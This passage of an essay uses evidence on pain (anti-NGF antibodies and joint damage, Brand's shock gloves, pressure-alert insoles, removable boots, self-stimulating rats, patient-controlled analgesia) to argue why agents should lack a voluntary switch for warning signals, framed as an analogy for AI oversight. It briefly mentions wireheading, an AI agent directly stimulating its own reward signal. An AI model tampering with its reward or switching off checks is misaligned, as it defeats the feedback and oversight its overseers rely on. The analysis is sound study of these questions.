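A similar antibody, fasinumab, seems to have the same problem. *Fasinumab for osteoarthritis* (Khan, Moeen and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials with 9,429 participants. Injecting 1 mg every four weeks reduced pain by about one point more than placebo on a ten-point scale, which is close to the smallest difference that patients notice. The researchers also warn of a higher risk of joint damage and joint replacement.

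### Overuse or a direct effect of the drug

Patients whose knees stopped hurting may have walked more, rested less and worn out their joints. Alternatively, joints may need nerve growth factor to maintain themselves, in which case blocking it would damage them however the patient behaved. The trials are evidence about the loss of pain only to the extent that overuse explains the damage. Researchers have had a similar dispute over whether loading or blood flow explains the damage in Charcot joints.

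An experiment on rats gives good evidence that relieving pain can lead to joint damage through overuse. In *Nerve growth factor inhibition with tanezumab influences weight-bearing and subsequent cartilage damage* (2017), researchers tore the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. Untreated rats limped during the first week and walked normally again within two to four weeks. Rats given tanezumab from the start did not limp, and had worse cartilage damage. The drug caused no extra damage if the researchers waited three to eight weeks before giving it. Amputating the lower leg of some untreated rats, so that the injured knee carried no weight, prevented the cartilage damage completely.

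The damage seems to have depended on walking on a fresh injury that would normally have caused a limp. If the antibody were simply toxic to cartilage, the delay should have made less difference. But the rats did not develop the bone loss seen in patients, so the experiment may have reproduced only part of what happens in humans.

*Anti-NGF treatment worsens subchondral bone and cartilage measures while improving symptoms* reports a similar pattern in rabbits. For the first half of the experiment, treated animals put more weight on the operated leg than untreated ones. Three rabbits on the higher dose did especially well on this test but had more cartilage damage and denser bone under the cartilage. The researchers interpret this as overloading, though three rabbits are too few to be strong evidence.

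Several findings in patients are harder to explain by overuse:

- The FDA counted 33 joint events in joints that had looked healthy on X-ray, and 31 of them were in patients taking tanezumab. More patients took tanezumab than the comparison drug, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Someone whose bad knee stops hurting may walk more and load the good knee too, but some of the damage was in shoulders, which do not carry the body's weight.
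- Patients on the lower dose had about 2.6 times the rate of joint events seen with NSAIDs, without significantly better pain relief. If relief alone led people to overuse their joints, similar relief should have caused similar damage. It is possible that the antibody removed brief, sharp warnings that a pain questionnaire would miss, but the trials did not test this.
- There is a plausible biological route. Becker and colleagues explain that cells in the blood vessels beneath the cartilage produce nerve growth factor close to nerve fibres that respond to it, so blocking it could change the blood supply. Mice without the receptor also form less bone.

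Other results fit either explanation. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Osteoarthritis Pain*, describe mice with damaged knees that had less pain and worse cartilage after gene editing removed their nerve growth factor. The FDA found that taking NSAIDs with tanezumab made joint destruction two to three times as likely. The combination might have removed more pain, or the drugs might have harmed the joint together.

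A newer drug could help decide between the explanations. LEVI-04 mainly blocks neurotrophin-3, a relative of nerve growth factor. In *LEVI-04, a Novel neurotrophin-3 Inhibitor, Substantially Improves Pain and Function* (2024), Conaghan, Guermazi and colleagues gave the drug or a placebo to 518 people with knee arthritis and found no increase in joint damage over 20 weeks. If longer trials confirm this, arthritis pain can be relieved without damaging joints.

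However, the trial was too small and short to show this. About 390 people received the drug for 20 weeks, or roughly 150 patient-years. At the rate seen with the lower dose of tanezumab, about six joint events would be expected, and probably fewer, because most tanezumab events appeared late in treatment or after it ended. The drug also relieved only slightly more pain than placebo. Rheumatology Republic's *Early evidence for targeting neurotrophins in osteoarthritis* gives average reductions of 2.8 to 3.1 points with the drug and 2.3 with placebo, so patients on the drug had only a little more reason to use their knees harder. The same article quotes the rheumatologist Tonia Vincent, who still finds it "intuitive" that effective pain relief increases the load on joints and makes the disease worse.

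Both explanations are probably partly right. The rat experiments show that removing pain from a newly injured joint can make the injury worse, but overuse does not easily explain the damaged shoulders or the difference between tanezumab and NSAIDs. The trials are therefore good evidence that these antibodies damage joints, but weaker evidence that losing pain does.

### Pain that does not stop

Many people have pain that continues when it no longer helps them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 24.3% of American adults had chronic pain in 2023, meaning pain on most days or every day over three months. For 8.5% of adults, it limited their life or work on most days. Congenital insensitivity to pain is much rarer. Nesse and Schulkin think excess pain is more common because it reduces reproductive success less than a lack of pain does.

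A person with a voluntary switch could end chronic pain immediately. Because people have no such switch, a fault in the pain system can make someone suffer for decades, even if they know that nothing else is wrong. This is a major disadvantage of keeping the signal outside the agent's control, and anyone who argues for this has to take it into account.

Chronic pain often involves sensitisation, in which the nervous system amplifies its response. *Monoclonal Antibodies for Chronic Pain Treatment* (Sánchez-Robles, Girón and colleagues, 2021) describes two effects of sensitisation. A painful stimulus hurts more than it used to (hyperalgesia), and a harmless one, such as a light touch, starts to hurt (allodynia). Sensitisation can happen in the nerve endings or in the spinal cord and brain.

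In an arthritic knee, inflamed tissue releases nerve growth factor and other substances. Nerve endings take up the growth factor and carry it to the body of the nerve cell. The cell then becomes easier to excite and releases more of the chemicals that pass signals to the spinal cord. If the signals continue long enough, neurons in the spinal cord and brain also become more responsive. This may be why some patients have severe pain from joints that look only slightly damaged.

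Sensitisation is useful in the short term. Nesse and Schulkin note that a tender wound discourages movement that would reopen it. They also suggest that repeated pain is a sign that the body's present defences are too weak, so a lower pain threshold could be worth the extra false alarms. An animal that keeps getting hurt probably lives somewhere dangerous, so under the smoke detector principle it should be more cautious.

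The trouble is that a lower threshold produces more pain, which can lower the threshold again. Suppose that each episode of pain makes the nerves sensitive enough to cause g further episodes on average. One injury then leads to a total of

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

episodes, provided that g is less than 1. The total is 2 if g is 0.5 and 10 if g is 0.9. If g reaches 1, the series never settles, and the pain can outlast the injury indefinitely. Real nerves are much more complicated, but the sum shows how a modest increase in sensitivity could turn a useful response into a permanent one.

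Nesse and Schulkin speculate that further mechanisms have evolved to stop this runaway feedback, and that chronic pain can develop when they fail. They suggest that painkillers may interfere with the signals that normally end sensitisation. In one study they cite, repeated doses of opioids made rats' pain after surgery last longer. If the same happens in people, suppressing pain could sometimes contribute to chronic pain.

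Chronic pain may have been less common among our ancestors than it is today. Nesse and Schulkin mention sedentary lives and modern drugs as possible causes of an increase, and say that studies of hunter-gatherers would help to test this. If chronic pain was much rarer in the past, selection for a way to turn it off would have been weaker.

Long-lasting pain is not necessarily useless. Osteoarthritis pain can last for years, but it often gets worse when the patient puts weight on the joint and eases with rest, so it may still discourage harmful loading. Sánchez-Robles and colleagues describe chronic pain as a disease that has lost its function of signalling danger, which is too sweeping for osteoarthritis.

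### Attempts at more selective relief

An ideal drug would remove the excess pain and leave the useful warnings. The sodium channel Nav1.7 looked like a promising drug target because people born without a working version feel no pain but are otherwise mostly healthy. The results have been disappointing. Becker and colleagues describe a Pfizer drug that blocked Nav1.7 but did not significantly outperform placebo in 135 people with painful nerve damage from diabetes. In another trial, of 235 people with pain after dental surgery, the drug was no better than ibuprofen. It may have failed because it could not easily reach the nerve endings inside the spinal cord, where the pain signal seems to stop in people born without the channel.

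Suzetrigine, which the FDA approved in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain in adults, blocks a related channel called Nav1.8. This channel is found mainly in pain-sensing nerve cells outside the brain and spinal cord, so the drug should avoid the effects on the brain that make opioids addictive. But the same nerves carry the pain of a wound that is healing normally and of one that has reopened, so blocking Nav1.8 reduces both. The joint damage seen with tanezumab often took most of a year to appear, so acute treatment is too short to reveal any similar damage from suzetrigine.

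### When suppression is safe

Longer pain relief is more likely to hide a real danger, even if each dose is very unlikely to do so. If each pain alarm that treatment silences has an independent 1% chance of being real, the chance of missing at least one real danger after n alarms is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% after 10 alarms, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A few days of relief after an operation might silence a handful of alarms, whereas years of relief from arthritis could silence hundreds.

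*Long-term use of drugs used for knee osteoarthritis* compared people who had received a knee replacement with people who had not. Continuous use of NSAIDs for more than five years was associated with more than twice the risk of knee replacement seen with less than a year of use, but the risk did not rise with longer use of opioids or other painkillers. People with worse knees probably take NSAIDs for longer, which could explain the association even if the drugs do no harm. The opioid result is only weak evidence against the idea that pain relief itself raises the risk, because opioids work poorly for arthritis over long periods and may have left patients with most of their pain.

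How quickly the pain can come back also matters. Someone who takes a tablet for a sore ankle will usually feel the ankle again within hours. Half a dose of tanezumab is still in the body after about 22 days, so a patient who suspects a problem cannot quickly restore the warning by skipping the next injection. Stopping the drug may also come too late to save the joint. Among patients who developed the more severe type of joint destruction, 60% later had a joint replaced.

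Medical supervision helps only if it detects the danger in time. Patients in the largest tanezumab trial were supervised far more closely than most people with arthritis, with X-rays of both hips, knees and shoulders at the start and at weeks 24, 56 and 80. But the FDA's advisers concluded that the monitoring had not reduced joint destruction, because the damage was irreversible by the time an X-ray showed it. Brand's leprosy patients did better with much simpler methods. They could see a new wound on a foot and rest the foot before the wound got worse, whereas a patient with a painless knee may take hundreds of thousands of steps between X-rays.

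## What people and animals do when they can switch the signal off

The second step of the argument is that agents able to silence their pain at will would often do so when they should not. People and animals who had a switch they could use from one moment to the next provide better evidence for this than children born without pain, who never had that choice, or patients taking tanezumab, who could not get the pain signal back for weeks.

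### Brand's artificial pain

Paul Brand led a project at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, to build a substitute pain system for people who had lost their own. Gwern summarises the account in Brand's memoir. The team made gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. The team then added electric shocks, but Brand saw patients switch them off, do the dangerous task and switch them back on.

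Brand himself told part of this story in a 1978 interview, reprinted in *God's Astounding Laws of Nature* (Yancey, 2003). He described a glove that gave a shock when the wearer pressed too hard. He had seen a patient get the shock while turning a screwdriver, overrule it and switch it off. Brand concluded that a useful system must have no switch, or one the patient could not reach.

This is a doctor's recollection rather than a trial. Brand does not say how many patients used the glove or how often they switched it off, and he says only that the man with the screwdriver "might" injure himself as a result. Gwern treats the patients' behaviour as the ultimate cause of the project's failure, but in the interview Brand also blames the hardware. The metal and electronic parts broke down after a few hundred uses, whereas each pain cell in the body has to work millions of times. The glove would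 therefore have failed even if every patient had responded to its signals.

Brand was also an unusually strong supporter of pain. He told Yancey that pain's one legitimate fault was that nobody could switch it off, but guessed that less than 1% of pain was out of control. A quarter of American adults have chronic pain, which is hard to reconcile with that guess. In an article adapted from his memoir, Brand admits that working with people who lacked pain may have skewed his perspective.

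Still, the story is believable. Patients turned the shocks back on, so they seem to have wanted the protection in general but not during the job at hand. That might sometimes be sensible, since a worker may have good reason to finish a job that hurts.

A simple model shows when the switch would do harm. Suppose that finishing a job is worth b to the worker now, and will on average cause him damage worth H later. He should finish only if b is greater than H. But if he gives later damage only a fraction δ of its proper weight, he will finish whenever b is greater than δH. He therefore makes a mistake when

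δH < b < H

If the damage H is 30 and δ is 0.2, he will wrongly finish any job worth between 6 and 30. A shock that he cannot turn off adds an immediate penalty s, so he finishes a job only if its value b is greater than δH + s. This fully corrects his choices only when s = (1 − δ)H, which is 24 here. A weaker shock leaves some of the mistakes. A shock of 40 makes him wrongly abandon jobs worth between 30 and 46, because the damage is only 30.

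A worker who valued the future as much as the present would not need the shock, and being able to switch it off would not harm him. A painless warning adds nothing to s, so in this model it can help only someone who did not know about the damage.

### Insoles that warn of pressure

Some people with diabetes lose feeling in their feet and cannot feel when pressure is injuring them. *The role of foot pressure measurement in the prediction and prevention* (Chatwin, Abbott and colleagues, 2019) describes how high pressure thickens the skin, which then presses harder on the tissue underneath until that tissue breaks down into an ulcer. About 40% of patients whose ulcer has healed get another within a year. Special shoes and insoles reduce this risk considerably, but many patients do not wear them.

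In 2019 Caroline Abbott and colleagues published a randomised trial of a warning system for such patients. All the participants had nerve damage from diabetes and a recent foot ulcer, and they wore insoles with pressure sensors for up to 18 months. In one group, a smartwatch alerted patients by sound, picture and vibration when pressure on part of the foot stayed high for too long. The other group wore the same insoles without alerts, so any difference between the groups should come from the warnings rather than the cushioning.

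*Stepping Forward* (Lazarou, Fiska and colleagues, 2024), a review of 11 studies of foot sensors and protective devices, reports a 71% lower incidence of ulcers with the alerts. It gives the trial's size as 90, the number enrolled, but only 58 people completed the trial, and the table shows the results for those 58.

| | Alerts | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 26 |
| Total days of follow-up | 11,835 | 8,638 |
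| Ulcers | 4 | 10 |
| Participants with at least one ulcer | 4 | 6 |

Participants had about 12 ulcers per 100 patient-years with alerts and 42 without, a reduction of 71%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 7% to 91%, and two more ulcers in the alert group would have cut the estimate to 56%. The number of people who got an ulcer did not differ significantly between the groups, so the result depends partly on a few people in the comparison group who had several. The loss of 32 participants is also a concern, because those who found the alerts annoying may have been the ones who left.

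Wearing time seemed to matter. Among participants who wore the system for at least 4.5 hours a day, the alerts reduced ulcers by 86%, though this was an exploratory analysis of a small trial. People who wear a device diligently probably look after their feet in other ways too, but the comparison was with equally diligent people who received no alerts.

Lazarou and colleagues also describe participants learning to avoid the alerts. They may have learned which activities put too much pressure on their feet and eased the load in advance. But participants could also avoid alerts by leaving the shoes at home, so fewer alerts would be weak evidence of healthier feet. The ulcer count is much better evidence because taking off the watch cannot lower it.

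The insole alerts apparently worked even though people could ignore them, whereas Brand's patients ignored their warnings. The most likely reason is that the insole alerts were easy to obey. The wearer had to sit down or shift their weight for a while, but the man with the screwdriver had to stop work. The insole users had also had an ulcer recently and had volunteered for a long study, so they may have cared more about future damage than most people do. The comparison is loose because Brand gives no figures and the trial never tested shocks.

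Two other studies in the review fit this explanation. In one, 132 patients had a mat at home that checked their feet for early signs of ulcers. Using it interrupted them very little, because they only had to stand on it for a moment. Over 34 weeks, 86% of them used it on at least three days a week on average.

The other followed 17 patients for three months with insoles that gave alerts. Those who received at least one alert every two hours followed the advice to relieve pressure 52.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% for those who received fewer. This is mild evidence that frequent alerts did not lead people to ignore them. However, the study did not randomly assign the number of alerts, and even the group that received more alerts ignored almost half of them.

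A warning system also has to detect the danger. Lazarou and colleagues describe a patient with severe nerve damage who walked with a screw embedded in one shoe. Pressure readings from that foot did not change significantly, though they rose in the other foot, so someone who obeyed every alert from such an insole could still have walked on the screw.

### Boots that patients can take off

A trial of two treatments for diabetic foot ulcers comes closer to testing Brand's advice to put the switch out of reach. Doctors often give patients with these ulcers a rigid boot that takes pressure off the wound. The boot works only while the patient wears it, and in one study that used activity monitors, patients wore theirs for 28% of their steps. The simplest remedy is to wrap the same boot in bandage or plaster so that the patient cannot take it off.

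The trial randomly assigned 50 patients to a removable boot or a wrapped one for 12 weeks or until the ulcer healed. Lazarou and colleagues report that ulcers healed in 82.6% of patients with the wrapped boot (19 of 23) and 51.9% of those with the removable one (14 of 27). The ulcers that healed took an average of 42 days with the wrapped boot and 58 days with the removable one.

This result shows that patients do worse when they can easily remove a safeguard, even when they already have a wound and a doctor has told them what to do. It is much better evidence than the story of the glove, because the two groups differed mainly in whether they could take the boot off. But the boot is a protection rather than a signal, so the result does not directly show what people would do with a switch for pain.

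A patient cannot remove the wrapped boot to sleep, wash or check whether it has caused a new sore. Doctors have to decide in advance who can safely wear one, and if they are wrong, the patient cannot easily correct the mistake.

### Electrodes in the brain

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let each rat press a lever to receive a short burst of current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent between 75% and 92% of the session pressing. They mostly stopped when the researchers turned off the current. AI researchers later used the term wireheading for similar behaviour in machines, where an agent directly stimulates its own reward signal.

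The often-repeated story that rats starved to death at the lever comes from later research, not this experiment, and the result depends heavily on the conditions. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy let rats press for either food or stimulation for only one hour a day. Some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger, spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive. But a year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had given rats access to both at all hours, and those rats ate enough to maintain their weight.

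The rats were adding a reward rather than silencing a pain, so these experiments do not directly test the second step. They do show that an animal will work very hard for a signal that bypasses the sensor and transmission stages of its feedback channel. The current did not feed the rats or keep them safe, but their brains responded as if something good had happened. Whether this killed them depended on how much time they had left for eating.

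A human case involves both relief and reward. In 1986 the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with chronic pain who used a dial to control the current to an electrode in her thalamus, a relay for sensory signals deep in the brain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she used it all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current.

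At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back soon afterwards. Like Brand's patients who reconnected the shocks, she wanted different things at different times. She could see that she would be better off with the switch out of reach, but could not keep it there by herself. Her case is limited evidence about painkilling, because it is a single, very unusual case and she may have been seeking the erotic sensations rather than relief.

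TIME's *Surgery* describes a 63-year-old man at Massachusetts General Hospital who was dying of throat and sinus cancer. Even with frequent injections of a morphine-like drug, he could barely tolerate the pain. Surgeons then gave him an electrical implant, and for the last three months of his illness he could switch off the worst of the pain with a button on a box in his shirt pocket.

His doctors already knew what was causing the pain and could not operate again. He could do himself little further damage by ignoring the signal, so H in the earlier model was close to zero and a voluntary switch was clearly good for him.

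### Lame chickens and arthritic rats

Animals sometimes choose painkillers, and they seem to do so according to need. Chickens bred for meat grow so fast that many go lame. In a 2000 study, T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered lame and healthy birds two feeds of different colours, one of which contained carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. After the birds had a chance to learn the difference, the lame ones ate more of the drugged feed than the healthy ones did, and the lamest birds took the largest share of it.

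The pattern suggests that the lame birds were treating their pain and took more of the drug when they were in more pain. If the drug were simply pleasant, healthy birds should have sought it out too. In 2001, Francis Colpaert and colleagues found something similar in rats using fentanyl, an opioid that does produce pleasure. Rats with arthritis drank more of it than healthy rats, and they drank less once a steroid had reduced their inflammation.

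It is harder to know whether the relief was good for the chickens. A lame bird that feels better may walk more on a damaged leg, as the rats with torn knee cartilage did when given tanezumab. But carprofen also reduces inflammation, and a lame bird that cannot reach food and water is already in danger. Farmers usually slaughter these chickens within a couple of months of hatching, so slow joint damage might never show.

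These experiments count against a strong version of the second step, in which any agent with access to relief would take as much as it could. But the painkillers were slower and milder than an electrode, and the animals got them by eating a particular feed rather than by flipping a switch. An animal that could end its pain instantly might behave more like the rats at the lever.

### Patient-controlled analgesia

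Hospitals routinely give patients a switch with limits. In patient-controlled analgesia, someone recovering from an operation presses a button, and a pump delivers a small dose of an opioid into a vein. Staff set the size of the dose and a lockout interval, during which further presses have no effect. If each dose is d milligrams and the lockout is L minutes, the patient can receive at most about

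60d / L

milligrams an hour. With 1 mg of morphine and a lockout of 6 minutes, both typical settings, the limit is 10 mg an hour, however often the patient presses. Staff can also cap the total over several hours, and a key or code keeps the patient from changing the settings.

The lockout gives each dose time to work before the pump can deliver another. Without it, someone in severe pain might press five times before feeling the first dose, then get the combined effect of all five. Many pumps also record presses that deliver no dose. If a patient presses 40 times in an hour and receives 10 doses, the nurse can see that the settings are probably too low, or that the patient has misunderstood the button.

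Patients mostly seem to use this control well. A 2015 Cochrane review by Ewan McNicol and colleagues combined 49 trials that compared these pumps with opioids given in other ways, such as injections from a nurse. Over the first day, patients with pumps had pain scores about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale. They also used slightly more opioid, with the difference equivalent to about 7 mg of morphine over the day. About 15% of them had itching, compared with 8% of the others, but other side effects were similarly common in the two groups.

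Opioids can stop a person's breathing. Drowsiness usually comes first, and a patient who is too drowsy to press the button receives no more of the drug. This protection works only if nobody else presses the button. When a relative presses it for a sleeping patient, the pump keeps delivering the drug, and some patients have died this way. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned about the practice in 2004.

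Staff can bypass the same protection by also setting the pump to deliver a steady background dose. In 2010 Jessica George and colleagues combined 14 randomised trials and found that a background dose multiplied the odds of dangerously slow breathing by about 4.7. The confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 18, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but an increase is what one would expect if the patient's own drowsiness normally limits the dose.

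Patient-controlled analgesia gives the patient less control than Brand's glove did. The patient decides when to have relief, since nobody else can feel the pain, but the staff limit how much relief is possible and can examine the wound while the pain is weaker. It also lasts only a few days, in a hospital, after surgeons have dealt with the injury. Sending someone home with such a pump and an undiagnosed pain in the abdomen would be much riskier.

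The limits also protect patients only if staff set them correctly. If a nurse enters a morphine concentration lower than the actual one, each press delivers too much, and the lockout is calculated for the wrong dose. In 2003 Kim Vicente and colleagues estimated that programming errors with one type of pump killed between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 339,000 of the patients who used it. Locking the settings does not prevent these deaths, and it stops a patient who notices the mistake from correcting it.

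## Why natural selection left no voluntary switch for pain

A hospital can give a patient a button for pain relief because staff limit in advance how much of the drug it can deliver. Nobody set such limits for our ancestors, so a pain switch in their nervous systems would have been only as safe as their own judgement. This suggests a reason for the third step of the argument from pain to AI oversight, which is that natural selection left animals without a voluntary switch because they would have used it badly. Drugs and electrodes now give people such switches, but they are far too recent for natural selection to have responded.

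The explanation is plausible, but it has rivals. Nervous systems also suppress pain quite often and sometimes completely, though seldom at will.

### A switch compared with a gate

An illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how a voluntary switch could be harmful when a conditional gate is useful. Suppose that silencing a pain gains an animal 1 unit of reproductive success when this is the right decision and costs it 20 units when it is wrong. The gain might be a meal that the animal would otherwise have abandoned, and the loss a leg that never heals properly. Leaving the pain alone scores 0. If the animal is right with probability p, silencing pain changes its success on average by

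p × 1 − (1 − p) × 20 = 21p − 20

Suppose switching off pain gains an animal 1 unit of fitness when it helps and loses 20 when it harms. An animal that judges correctly 90% of the time loses 1.1 units per use on average (0.9 − 2.0), so natural selection would act against a voluntary switch even though it usually helps. Now suppose the nervous system silences pain only in response to a cue, such as an attacking predator, and that doing so helps 99% of the time. The average is then a gain of 0.79 units (0.99 − 0.20), so this mechanism can evolve.

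A switch or gate breaks even when its decisions are right 20/21 of the time, or about 95%. An animal that was right 97% of the time would gain 0.37 from a switch, while a gate with a cue that was right only 94% of the time would lose 0.26. If a wrong decision did 5 units of harm instead of 20, the animal that is right 90% of the time would gain 0.4 from a switch. In this model, then, voluntary control is harmful only when the agent is right less often than the break-even rate, which rises with the harm done by a wrong decision.

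To use a pain switch reliably, an animal would need more than knowledge of its injuries. Patients who take off a protective boot have usually heard from a doctor why they should wear it. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* describes a theory that animals are mostly unaware of what helps them survive and instead act to get pleasant feelings and end unpleasant ones. If that is right, an animal would be most tempted to use the switch when its pain was worst, which is often when its injury is worst. It might then use the switch at the wrong time much more often than its knowledge would suggest.

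The model leaves out the possibility that an animal can tell when it is likely to be right. An animal that is right 90% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time when it feels certain. If it used the switch only then, it would do as well as the gate. A switch therefore harms only animals that cannot recognise the safe cases, or that can but also silence pain in other cases.

### Why a warning needs force

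Nobody would want to switch off a painless warning, so why we have no switch depends partly on why pain is unpleasant. In *The Solar Economy*, an excerpt from *The Greatest Show on Earth*, Dawkins imagines mutants whose brains signal damage with a painless red flag. Torture would not work on them, but he thinks they might fare worse in the wild because they could ignore damage so easily. He notes that people with congenital insensitivity to pain can learn a sort of red flag, and that some set timers to remind themselves to change position. They still get injured, though a learned flag may be much weaker than one built into the brain.

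Dawkins's suggestion explains why a warning should be hard to overrule, but a painless signal could be hard to overrule too. In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) describe a self-driving car whose reward function puts a high value on avoiding danger. The car could presumably drive safely without feeling anything, which they take as a reason to look for a further function of felt pain. Others doubt that there is one. *Phenomenal consciousness* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that our conscious minds could do everything they do just as well unconsciously. In explaining why agents cannot switch off pain, it matters less whether the signal is felt than whether the agent can remove its force.

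Gwern explains why pain should have such force using an example from the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who imagined a mind that enjoys running across burning sand to reach water because running is the best plan. But the sand may be hotter than expected, or there may be no water. If the mind's feelings depend entirely on its plan, they cannot warn it that the plan is wrong. Real pain comes from the burning feet whatever the runner believes, so a planning error cannot remove the warning.

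On this account, pain counts against an action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. People accept the pain of a vaccination, and a few have cut off a trapped hand to save their lives. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* reports that rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new place. In each case the pain continues and keeps adding up, so if the expected benefit never arrives, it will eventually change the decision. An agent that could switch off its pain could do so the first time it followed a mistaken plan, and it would then lose the evidence that the plan was mistaken.

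Gwern extends the idea to fatigue. He cites a theory that mental effort becomes unpleasant because it takes time from other tasks, so tiredness makes people stop and reconsider even if they have not thought about the alternatives. He gives the endurance cyclist Jure Robič as an example of someone who could ignore fatigue, noting that Robič kept riding through hallucinations and died on his bicycle. But Robič died in a collision with a car on a training ride, which could happen to any cyclist.

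### How selection could produce a penalty

Gwern's account is an argument rather than an experiment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested a related idea by searching for the reward function that gave a simulated animal the highest fitness. The animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one unit of fitness for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking gave it no fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let animals learn from each one for a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

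Rewarding the animal only when it was not hungry worked very badly, although it was the obvious choice. The best reward function gave the animal −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so thirst carried a penalty of 0.04 even though it had no direct effect on fitness. Every function that beat the best fitness-only function penalised thirst. But the penalty had to be about the right size, and some functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the animal did poorly overall.

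This helps explain why natural selection might penalize damage itself instead of leaving each animal to learn how damage affects its chances of having offspring. The narrow range of useful penalties also suggests that a pain signal can be too strong as well as too weak, so an animal that could adjust it at will would easily set it outside that range.

However, the simulation does not show why the learner cannot switch off the signal. Singh and colleagues place the critic, the part that computes the reward, inside the organism but outside the part that learns. The learner can change its reward by drinking, but it has no action that alters the critic. The researchers chose this arrangement at the start, so their search could not have found or rejected a switch.

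A better test would let simulated animals evolve a pain switch, then vary how well they judged when to use it. The method in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) might suit this. Its agents inherit reward functions from a parent, and those that maintain their energy live longer and have more offspring. Rewards for food and penalties for movement evolved from random starting points. Some populations instead evolved a reward for moving, which made them too active to forage efficiently, so selection does not always produce the best signal even in a simple world.

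### Pain as the price of acting

Kolodny and colleagues offer a more unusual explanation, in which pain keeps the signals from competing parts of the brain reliable. They start from costly signalling in animals. A peacock's tail is a burden that a weak male could not sustain, so it is a reliable sign of strength to a peahen. Chicks in a nest also use energy when they beg, which may discourage them from begging when they are not very hungry.

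The proposed model is an actor-critic system, a type of reinforcement learner in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) evaluates the results. This version has many actors, each with its own plan, such as "keep reaching into the brambles" or "pull back". An actor must give up some credit before it can control behaviour, and it then gains or loses credit according to the result. Pain is the initial loss of credit. The loss is the same for all actors, but those with a good record have more credit and can bear it more easily.

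Deducting credit for each action could weed out bad plans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan loses 5 points of credit each time it acts and gains 10 each time it succeeds, with no further penalty for failure. A plan that works 80% of the time gains 8 − 5 = 3 points per attempt on average. One that works 40% of the time loses 1 point, so it eventually runs out of credit and stops. Without the deduction, the bad plan would gain 4 points per attempt and never stop. A voluntary switch would be harmful because whichever plan was in control could use it to avoid the deduction.

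Kolodny and colleagues place the actors in loops that connect the cortex with the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. A map of the mouse brain suggests there are about 50 such loops. The researchers predict that these loops carry a record of each actor's credit, separate from the record of expected reward, and that pain depletes that credit. They also predict that adding pain-like costs to an artificial actor-critic system would make it perform better than ordinary reinforcement learning. They leave both tests to future research.

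The theory does not explain why the brain could not suppress a bad actor directly, a serious gap that its proponents acknowledge. They say that pain is not necessarily better than direct suppression, and that it may have become established by accident, after which no small change could improve on it. They compare this to chicks begging in a nest, where a chick that stays quiet while the others call goes hungry, even if every chick would be better off with less noise. If they are right, the lack of a switch is partly a matter of history, and pain is weaker evidence that engineers should copy the arrangement.

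### Other explanations for the missing switch

Natural selection can favour only the variants that arise, and perhaps no mutation ever produced a voluntary switch for pain. Nesse and Schulkin report that genes account for about 40% of the differences in pain sensitivity between people, and that some gene variants change it two- or threefold. Selection can act on this variation to make pain stronger or weaker, but the variation does not show that voluntary control over pain varies in the same way.

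Another possible explanation is developmental constraint, meaning that any change that created a switch would also damage something else. This is credible because the body's own opioids affect breathing and digestion as well as pain, and the body makes endorphins and a stress hormone from the same molecule. But breathing shows that evolution can combine voluntary control with a safeguard. People can hold their breath to swim underwater until rising carbon dioxide makes the urge to breathe irresistible. A similar arrangement for pain might let someone turn off the pain of a sore ankle for ten minutes at most.

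Vacchablogga's *The evolution of pain* (2020), a personal blog post, proposes that evolution was also constrained by having to begin with animals too simple to protect themselves by planning alone. A creature that felt only pleasure could protect its legs if it understood that healthy legs would bring more pleasure than broken ones. A simpler animal could not make this comparison, but pain would still push it to get away from harm. Perhaps a switch for pain became useful only when humans began to plan well, and there has been too little time since then for one to evolve.

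The lack of a switch for pain may also be a by-product of how all the senses work. People cannot turn off hearing or smell at will either, and closing the eyes blocks light without switching off vision. If perception is largely involuntary, the lack of control over pain may need no special explanation. Still, an animal that could deafen itself might do so at the wrong moment, so the risk of misuse could also explain why the other senses have no switch.

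The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation for the missing switch | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Animals would have misused it | People with more control over their pain injure themselves more often, even when they know the risks equally well |
| No suitable mutation arose | Voluntary control hardly varies with genes, and the rare person who has it does well |
| Developmental constraint | Gene variants that increase control also disrupt something else, such as breathing |
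| By-product of how perception works | Pain is no harder to control at will than an equally intense sound or smell |

One practical test would be to compare injuries in people who respond strongly to hypnosis with injuries in people who do not. The comparison would have to control for personality and occupation, and it could miss harms that mattered to our ancestors but that modern medicine may prevent. Simulations could also show how reliable an agent must be before a switch stops being harmful. Without such tests, misuse is a good explanation of why a switch would have been harmful, but we have not established that it is the reason we lack one.

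### How the body suppresses its own pain

The brain has a system for blocking pain signals, and some badly injured people feel no pain for hours. Kolodny and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that other processes in the body can modulate pain but that only artificial means, such as drugs or surgery, can abolish it entirely.

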